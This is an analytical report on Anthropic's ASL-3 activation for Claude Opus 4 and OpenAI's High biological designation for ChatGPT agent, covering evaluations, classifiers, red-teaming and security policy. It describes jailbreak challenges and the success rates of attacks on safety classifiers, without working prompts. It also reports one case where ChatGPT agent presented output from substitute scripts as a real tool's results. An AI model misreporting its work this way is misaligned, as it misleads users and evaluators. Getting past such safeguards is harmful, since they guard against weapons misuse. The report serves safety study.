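In February, Anthropic's bar on the Virology Capabilities Test was expert-level performance in every branch of virology. It replaced this with the published expert average, which all its recent models exceeded, and declared the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought that declaration was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8 per cent, by OpenAI's o3, so the test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. They also quoted the test's developers as saying that the experts had internet access and answered questions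 within their own specialities. Breadth of knowledge, which had been a reason for discounting such scores in February, therefore cannot fully explain why a model beats the experts' 22.1 per cent average.

None of these tests involved laboratory work. In 2024, Anthropic had run a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. This suggested that the need for practical skill might protect the public less than many experts assume. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to support either conclusion firmly. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory trial, which had no results until 2026.

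### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The published thresholds alone do not explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Sonnet 4 matched Opus 4's score on the weapons questions and was also above the expert average in virology. It scored over 50 per cent on both long-form virology tasks, which was too high to rule ASL-3 out and in the range where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. Anthropic said these results left Sonnet 4 below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, but the relevant threshold for a model it wanted to release at ASL-2 was the lower one, for ruling ASL-3 out.

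Sonnet 4 produced much less uplift than Opus 4 in the planning trial and scored 28 points lower on the first virology task. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, and did not think its improvements were large enough to increase harm. This is reasonable evidence that Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4. But neither the policy nor the system card gives a figure for how far below the threshold a model must be, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 4 was far enough below it.

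The uplift figure of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 is also uncertain. It may be too low because the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. Even so, for the final version to reach an uplift of 2.8, its users would have had to average 70 per cent instead of 42, a larger gain than the difference between the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups.

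### Ruling out the next level

Before it could apply the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4, Anthropic had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerned help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic had added it on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release.

Every model tested scored clearly below the lower bound on four of six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty. Some answers on the other two were above it, partly because the models could find the solutions in published literature. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days discussing weapon design with versions of Opus 4 that had no refusal training. The expert found them somewhat helpful in at least one area, but judged the model about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had no clear threshold or human baseline yet for the unusual biology questions,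 and it treated Opus 4's similar performance to the earlier model as only weak evidence.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company broke a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, because the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no public definition. The objection is right about the safeguards. Anthropic had written down the capability that would trigger ASL-4, so it could test Opus 4 for it, but it had only promised to give details of the protections in a future update. If the tests had shown that Opus 4 needed those protections, the company would have had no published standard to apply.

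### A choice or an obligation

Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and provisional, which suggests that it went beyond what its rules demanded. The launch announcement supports both that reading and the reading that the rules required the activation. Anthropic wrote there that it must use a higher standard for models that have reached a threshold, and also for models that it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. It later wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than Anthropic is sure a model needs.

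The policy's wording suggests that Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards once it concluded that it could not make the case for ASL-2, whether or not Opus 4 was actually dangerous. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, the policy commits it to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold by applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that ASL-4 is unnecessary. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. The system card lists the ASL-3 Standard as "required" for Opus 4.

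Anthropic's voluntary step was to prepare the safeguards before it knew whether it would need them. If it had waited, the policy would have allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those had been inadequate, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or withdraw it. By preparing early, the company avoided that choice and could release Opus 4 before it had finished evaluating the model. Under the policy, testing and the resulting decision should ideally take about a month. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and that it was still working on the question.

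The obligation also depends on the company's judgement of its own model. No formula required Anthropic to say that it could not rule out ASL-3. The measured uplift was within its acceptable range, every plan had failed, and the score on the weapons questions was far below the threshold. A company determined to stay at ASL-2 could have used those results to argue its case, though it would have had to explain away the 83 per cent on the virology task and the specialists' concerns. Anthropic had less reason to try, since its safeguards were ready and it could release the model either way.

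Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold, which the company could not show in May.

### Epoch AI's review

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg asked how well developers' published tests measure the risk that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models can do this, but thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

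The two conclusions are consistent because they concern different burdens of proof. Weak tests cannot establish either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Ho and Berg argued that a low score on a biology benchmark is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes the real task difficult. By mid-2025, models scored high on most of the public benchmarks, so the results were no longer reassuring, but they did not prove that the models were dangerous.

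Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that chatbots increase the risk much. Making a weapon takes physical skill that people learn only by practice, and it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Written tests reveal little about either obstacle. Ho and Berg accepted this but did not think it settled the question, because virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. They expected that only physical trials could resolve the objections, but warned that these could mislead too. A trial with simple tasks in a ready-made laboratory would exaggerate how much a model helps, while a short trial with unmotivated volunteers might understate it.

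Ho and Berg also criticised Anthropic for not publishing the rubric for its planning trial or explaining where the limits of 2.8 and 5 came from, and they found the process behind the ASL-3 decision rather opaque. Readers therefore have to take the company's word for much of the evidence. Some secrecy protects dangerous information, but it is hard to see how the range of possible scores could help an attacker. Ho and Berg saw a conflict of interest in this secrecy, because a developer can avoid costly safeguards by testing or reporting too little. That incentive would have favoured finding Opus 4 safe, so it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards.

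Anthropic had also published more than anyone else. Ho and Berg compared eight developers.

| Developer | Published biological risk testing, by June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with thresholds for individual tests |
| OpenAI | Four evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Five evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly multiple-choice, without thresholds |
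| Meta | A statement that it had tested Llama 4, with almost no detail |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No results found |

Multiple-choice and other automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers published in July, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4, but Ho and Berg found no claim that it had run one on its current models.

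These differences make it hard to tell whether Opus 4 was unusually dangerous or only unusually well tested. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable overall, but nobody outside the companies knew how people using o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. The results that worried Anthropic most came from that trial, the long-form virology tasks, and the specialists' questioning. A developer that relied on multiple-choice tests would have had few comparable results.

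## What the ASL-3 Standard switched on, May 2025

From 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 ran under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which addresses misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which addresses theft. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the company's case that it had met the Deployment Standard. The public version leaves out the detailed threat models.

The Deployment Standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. It has seven criteria, including layered defences, red-teaming and fast repair, but no pass mark. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use a weapon, and to make each of them significantly harder. It acknowledged a stricter reading, under which the safeguards would have to cover every route or stop every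 attempt, but rejected it because the burden would be disproportionate and because the policy's rules on monitoring and repair are based on the expectation that some attacks will succeed. Testers had got past the safeguards before the release, so Anthropic could not have met the stricter version.

### The attacker Anthropic planned for

The safeguards are meant to stop a novice who relies on the model for a long time. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic concluded that the most serious threats take weeks to months to carry out, often fail, and include steps where people get stuck. Someone without expertise would have to return repeatedly with dozens of questions. Anthropic therefore did not design the safeguards to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent, although they often block these too.

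To get dozens of dangerous answers, the novice needs a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. The answers must also stay detailed and accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the Anthropic paper behind the main safeguard, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that novices cannot check scientific answers themselves, so they need a source that is right nearly every time. In a simplified model, they assume an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If a partial answer always led to failure, the attacker would complete ten steps about 0.6 per cent of the time and twenty steps about once in 27,000 attempts. They stress that the model is only an illustration, because real attackers can retry a failed step and some steps are easier than others.

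The assumption about time is the weakest part of the argument. A novice might get a complete plan in a few sessions and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic could not say with confidence how likely this was, and provisionally left it out of the main analysis. Yet the planning trial that had raised concern about Opus 4 measured help over at most two days. But every plan in the trial contained a fatal mistake, so anyone following one would probably have had to come back to the model for advice. That supports Anthropic's assumption for Opus 4, though the assumption would not hold for a model that could write a plan without such mistakes.

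### Real-time classifiers

The main layer is a set of real-time classifiers, language models that scan the user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous content as it appears. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: those that are prohibited, those that may be legitimate but relate to the threat, and those that are clearly harmless.

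In the training Sharma and colleagues describe, a helpful-only model first writes questions that cover the whole list and answers them. Software then multiplies these examples by varying their form and adding imitations of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Finally, the researchers train language models as classifiers to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The harmless examples keep the classifiers from learning to block everything that mentions a pathogen. If the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones.

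One classifier reads the input and a second reads the output. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far. If the estimate passes a cutoff, the system stops the answer. In training, each partial answer gets the label of the full answer, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

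Each of the two classifiers catches attacks that the other misses. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attacks from their red-teaming programme against different combinations of safeguards. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with ordinary refusal training. Refusal training, the main protection under ASL-2, had therefore made little difference to people who were trying to get around it. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent.

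The new real-time classifiers for Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold that triggered them also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic relied on its older protections for the other three while it considered extending the classifiers to some of them. The narrower coverage fits Anthropic's decision to concentrate on the most likely routes to harm.

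Stricter classifiers block more legitimate work. The first prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too much for a public product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version covering chemical weapons on a smaller model, trained with many more harmless examples. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent. People asking about chemistry noticed the extra refusals more than other users did.

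### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Anthropic expected people to get past the classifiers from time to time, so it added ways to notice this and close the gap.

Offline monitoring reviews conversations after they have happened, so it cannot stop Claude from giving an answer. Its classifiers can be larger and slower, and therefore more accurate, because no user is waiting. They can reveal jailbreaks that people are using, and they show how often the real-time classifiers block harmless content.

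Anthropic ran a bug bounty with HackerOne that pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, first on Claude 3.7 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers and then on Opus 4. Rewards run from $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that work on more questions and produce better answers. For a skilled person who needs 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The bounty works only if the finder cannot earn more by selling the jailbreak elsewhere, so Anthropic planned to compare its rewards with black-market prices.

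Threat intelligence firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. They also look for leaked API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach the model.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to write many variations of it, then retrains the classifiers on them. It expected this to take 1 to 10 days in many cases. An attack that exposed a deeper weakness might require a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months.

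The last layer is a system of exemptions for organizations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. Anthropic manually checks that an applicant is genuine, has reasonable security and has followed Anthropic's rules. It then lifts only certain restrictions and continues to monitor the account. Attackers could exploit the exemptions by deceiving the reviewers or stealing an approved customer's key. But exemptions also give honest specialists less reason to look for jailbreaks, and Anthropic gave this as one reason it expected few jailbreaks.

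### The evidence before release

People had attacked two earlier versions of the classifiers. In the first programme, described by Sharma and colleagues, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Classifiers that work as intended can therefore still fail to protect the model if the surrounding software does not block what they flag.

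The second test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average. After seven answers, each still needed at least three hours to get the eighth, so a jailbreak that worked on most of the questions still needed a lot of adjustment for the next one.

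Fifty hours is a little over a working week, and the policy defines the CBRN-3 threshold in terms of attackers who have funding and up to a year, so the classifiers would not stop a skilled, patient person for long. Anthropic's argument also depends on novices finding jailbreaks harder than the successful participants did. Those participants were expert jailbreakers, and automatic grading told them when an answer was good enough. A novice trying to build a real weapon would have to judge that alone. The argument further assumes that other people would be looking for the same weaknesses, and that Anthropic could repair them once someone reported or published them.

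Anthropic then ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to release.

| Prompts | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions, about 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out substantial detail | 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier system |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
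| WMDP, a public set of stand-in questions about hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The comparison with the earlier system is the most informative. The earlier classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, and the new ones let through about a quarter as many of the stored attacks, 1.7 per cent instead of 6.9. But people had designed those attacks against an older system and could not adapt them to the new one, so the result is better evidence about old attacks than about future ones. The two lowest scores are less worrying than they look, because both question sets leave out the most dangerous material. If anything, the 72.3 per cent suggests that the classifiers would also block a lot of ordinary virology.

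To test the repair process, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming and split them by date into two halves. It retrained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the first half and tested it on the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result took one or two hours, although deploying a new classifier could add days. The method works less well on attacks unlike those used in retraining, and the later attacks, which came from the same red-teaming programme, may resemble the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

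The repair also increased false alarms. The classifier wrongly blocked 21.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9 per cent. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training could probably limit this. If each repair had a similar effect and Anthropic did not correct it, the safeguards would gradually make the model useless to biologists.

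### Whether a jailbroken model is still dangerous

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, graders compared the details in each successful answer with those an unprotected model usually gives. The successful answers averaged 59 to 75 per cent of the unprotected model's score on seven of the eight questions, and slightly more than its score on the eighth. Participants had little reason to improve their answers once they had passed, so these figures probably understate what the jailbreaks could produce.

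A small trial gives more direct evidence. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group of eight had only the internet, and a second group of eight also had an unprotected model. The remaining eight had the protected model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, and the jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group.

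The jailbreak group gained no measurable advantage, even though it had an extra day because of early technical problems. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that it applies to others. With eight people in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### The limits Anthropic admitted

The classifiers that protected Opus 4 were smaller than those in the public challenge, and Anthropic had set them to raise fewer false alarms. Both changes could make them easier to get past. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers consistently resist attacks better. The release version scored better on the stored attacks, which suggests that improved training made up for at least some of the loss, but no public challenge had tested that version.

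Anthropic also acknowledged that some questions are much easier to get answered than others. In the first red-teaming programme, only four reports showed a way to get the hardest question answered, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. If a real attacker needed help with steps covered by the easy questions, the averages would overstate the protection. Few models used such classifiers at the time, and Anthropic expected attackers to get better at defeating them as more models adopted them.

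### A public jailbreak one day in five to ten

Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". Over 90 days, a plausible length for the project it had in mind, that is 9 to 18 days or less.

If each jailbreak stays usable for five days before Anthropic fixes it, the estimate allows for at most one new jailbreak every 25 to 50 days, or about two to four in 90 days. If fixes take ten days, it allows for half as many. Anthropic gave no calculation for the estimate and had no record of the released system to base it on.

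Nine to eighteen days is easily enough time to ask a few dozen questions, but the safeguards would make it harder to get help when a problem comes up. If the days with a working jailbreak fall at random, a novice who gets stuck would wait four to nine days on average for the next one. Ten such problems, each arising only after the last is solved, would add 40 to 90 days, so a 90-day project would take 130 to 180. That delay is a serious obstacle for someone impatient or afraid of being caught, but the project would still fit within the year that the policy allows an attacker. The protection would be greater if jailbroken answers were as poor as in the small trial.

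A jailbreak kept private could last longer. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find or buy one well before bounty hunters and others who publish or report jailbreaks found it. It also thought someone was unlikely to get substantial help by asking only questions that seemed harmless, because it had trained the classifiers to recognise such attempts.

If jailbreaks proved far more common than expected, Anthropic said it would very likely notice and could consider costlier defences. The Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate any change that seriously weakened the case for the safeguards and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic listed possible responses, such as stronger classifiers and higher rewards, but did not commit to any or say how many jailbreak days would require one.

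### Protecting the weights

The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal its model weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted attacks. It does not require this protection against states that specifically target the company, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources.

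Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Most are established good practice, such as allowing only approved software on staff computers and requiring extra review of changes to sensitive code. The company considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. Model weights are very large files, so a cap on how fast data can leave the network gives defenders time to notice a theft. At a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes an hour, copying one terabyte would take just over four days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary. They did not yet make an undetected theft very difficult when Opus 4 came out, but the company expected them to become low enough to do so over time.

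To access the weights, an employee also has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires after a limited time. A hacker who takes over one account therefore does not automatically gain access to the weights.

Anthropic had estimated that the standard would require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. At activation, 5.2 per cent worked in security or related roles, which met the commitment at the bottom of the range. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and hired testers were to continue simulating attacks. But the activation report includes no outside assessment of whether the finished controls worked, and Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to them among its remaining tasks.

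### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defines insiders as "sophisticated," regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

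Writing in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* the day after the launch, Greenblatt (2025) welcomed the new safeguards but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. He doubted that the change was small, since outsiders did not know how many employees could get access or which systems counted.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. In the policy's changelog, it gave two reasons related to weapons. First, the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. Second, few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the overall risk.

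The first reason is plausible for an employee who keeps a stolen copy or sells it to a single buyer. It is less convincing if the thief publishes the weights, because many people would then have an unguarded model and Anthropic could not fix it the way it fixes a jailbreak. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice a widely available copy and act to shut it down. Neither reason explains the timing, since both would have applied equally when the company rewrote the policy in October 2024.

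The revision kept the controls on these employees, including the two-person rule for those who request access to the weights, but Anthropic no longer had to show that such controls were good enough to stop them. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic could not have shown this. That is a reasonable inference from the timing, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

A later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, extends the dispute to the companies whose data centres hold the weights. Anthropic's security can be no better than theirs, and the standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. The post argues that this must include teams at the hosting companies, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them. Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, but those controls may not stop a partner's own management. One defence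 in the post's discussion was that people at a hosting company who can reach the weights also count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. A critic replied that this would raise the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. If that estimate is right, it is much harder to argue that only a few people could steal the weights.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that a spokesperson, asked about this, called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as sets of safeguards instead of classes of model. After the post appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy does define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. The journalist answered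 that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which would show that a model was approaching the next level, and that the current policy does not include them.

Anthropic had ended the commitment on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release. It said in the changelog that thresholds do not naturally form discrete levels, so defining the next level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. It promised instead to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentions the new promise but not the commitment it replaced.

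Anthropic therefore did not break the policy in force on 22 May. Because it tested Opus 4 for ASL-4 capabilities, the loss of the promised evaluations mattered less in practice than the missing ASL-4 safeguards. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at will, since the board must approve each revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, that process is internal, and it allowed Anthropic to withdraw a promise less than two months before it was due.

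One reader of the post asked whether a precautionary designation would trigger the promise to define the next level. The policy treats a model with that designation as though it had crossed the threshold, which suggests that it should. If only a confirmed crossing counted, a developer could keep releasing models under precautionary designations and never have to define the next level.

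## OpenAI's first High biological and chemical designations, July and August 2025

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, the level at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) called it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong safeguards should be. OpenAI also admitted that its capability tests rest on hard-to-check assumptions about how people make biological weapons.

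OpenAI did not say when its models would reach the High level. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach it. He also said that detecting misuse in 99 per cent of cases would not be enough. The systems needed "near perfection", with human reviewers catching anything the automated systems missed before it caused harm.

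OpenAI had already put early versions of the new safeguards on models rated below High, including o3, and used the experience to improve its monitors and human review. It made its first High designation 29 days after the forecast.

### The evidence on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It combines deep research's web search with the browser control of an earlier tool, Operator, and can also run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

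OpenAI based the decision on accumulated progress. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. OpenAI believed that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together push a model past the threshold. The threshold accounts for such gradual gains by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021.

The published capability tests all concern biology, though some of the outside specialists had chemistry expertise. OpenAI used biology as the indicator for both biological and chemical risk because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. It tested versions of the model without refusal training.

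| OpenAI's test | Result for ChatGPT agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of making a biological threat, graded by an AI model | Over 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing | About 20% |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology problems | No higher than earlier models | 40% on average |
| ProtocolQA, 108 written answers on faults in published laboratory protocols | Highest of any model, but under 42% | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
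| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| Scenarios for designing new threats, run by Signature Science | No significant help beyond existing resources | No score |

The 20 per cent expert figure comes from the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025).

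These results alone were little reason for OpenAI to change its verdict. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, had beaten the human average in virology. ChatGPT agent led on ProtocolQA but remained below the median expert, and a model with a browser can cheat on that test by looking up the published protocol. OpenAI had earlier reported 43 per cent for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert, but lowered the figure after further work to remove this contamination.

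Outside assessors found more cause for concern. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group found ChatGPT agent roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

The clearest result came from ten questions in World-Class Biology, a benchmark of rare expert knowledge. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent were no better than o3, its chance of getting four or more right would be at most about one in twenty. The improvement is probably real, but SecureBio had chosen questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions chosen because o3 does poorly on them.

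SecureBio's other tasks gave mixed results:

- The agent got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments in nearly every run.
- It got partway through a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading a control, and got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models.
- It could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results.
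- On two benchmarks it scored below o3, but the product had apparently changed during testing and was answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches.

Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. It gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request, which they considered a clearer pathway to harm.

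OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to use the model for three to five hours each. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. Its answers to knowledge questions approached expert level, but it was less reliable at tasks that required tools. The specialists expected it to most help graduate students and researchers from other fields, who already have laboratory experience, and thought it might reduce days of research to minutes. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person.

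The case for High came mostly from specialists' judgement and the agent's ability to search. Laboratory troubleshooting, the design of new threats and the unchanged virology scores counted against it. The specialists' view of who would benefit also fits the threshold poorly, because High concerns novices. However, the specialists did warn about a resourceful, persistent novice.

### Novices with and without the agent

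OpenAI also compared novices with and without ChatGPT agent, but it used a near-final version with safeguards, so the trial provides little evidence of what the unprotected model could do. After piloting the method with experienced red-teamers who had no biology background, OpenAI had a vendor recruit contractors trained in sciences other than biology. Participants took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other resources but no language model, and one with the agent. The quizzes required 10 to 15 long answers about producing abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax.

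| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that the agent did not have one. Smaller effects remain possible. The published confidence intervals for the difference in scores with the agent run from 3 points worse to 15 points better on the abrin quiz, and from 13 points worse to 11 points better on the anthrax quiz.

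The trial also lacked a group with an unprotected model, which Anthropic had included when it tested whether jailbreaks helped novices. Without one, nobody can tell whether the safeguards held the scores down or the model would have added little in an hour anyway. OpenAI cited the trial as evidence that people could not gather dangerous knowledge piece by piece over several sessions, though a one-hour quiz hardly tests that.

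### From refusal to account bans

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model repeatedly over weeks or months. It worked with outside specialists to trace how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, then looked for steps where failure would seriously delay or deter an attacker and where AI would help most. It also prepared for the possibility that the model would help experts with known threats, a danger the High threshold doesn't cover.

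OpenAI used this work to define three categories of content. Weaponization help, such as ways to evade DNA order screening, has no likely legitimate use. High-risk dual-use help includes detailed assistance with designing or growing a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. Low-risk content consists of general explanations that would not let someone carry out an experiment.

The first layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to answer dual-use questions without actionable detail. With this layer alone, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of prompts from biology PhDs who had tried to bypass its safeguards, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini. It responded safely to 96.9 per cent of difficult prompts resembling ordinary traffic.

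Two monitors check all the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier flags content about biology. A slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to a category and determines whether the user may see it.

| Monitor | Recall: share of relevant content it catches | Precision: share of flagged content that is relevant |
|---|---|---|
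| Topic classifier, on a sample representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the two monitors' errors were independent and the topic classifier did equally well on the difficult examples, together they would catch about 80 per cent of the dangerous examples. That is far from Heidecke's near perfection, but the examples included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitors should do better on ordinary requests. An attacker also needs many answers. With an 80 per cent chance of detection each time, ten dangerous answers would all get through about once in 10 million attempts. This calculation does not hold if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak that fools the monitors every time, which is why OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks its main concern.

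OpenAI accepted many false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous content. It also acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer. It considered these summaries unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

If someone does get a dangerous answer, the next safeguard is account enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to create a biological threat, ban them, and try to stop them from returning under other accounts. In extreme cases, OpenAI may notify the police. OpenAI tested this process with two days of red-teaming traffic. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

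A separate team fixes jailbreaks found through social media, the agent's traffic or a bug bounty. The bounty is open to researchers whom OpenAI invites or accepts, and their task is to get through several steps with a single jailbreak.

OpenAI was building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions. The system would still block help with weaponization. The programme's safety depends partly on the customers' own security.

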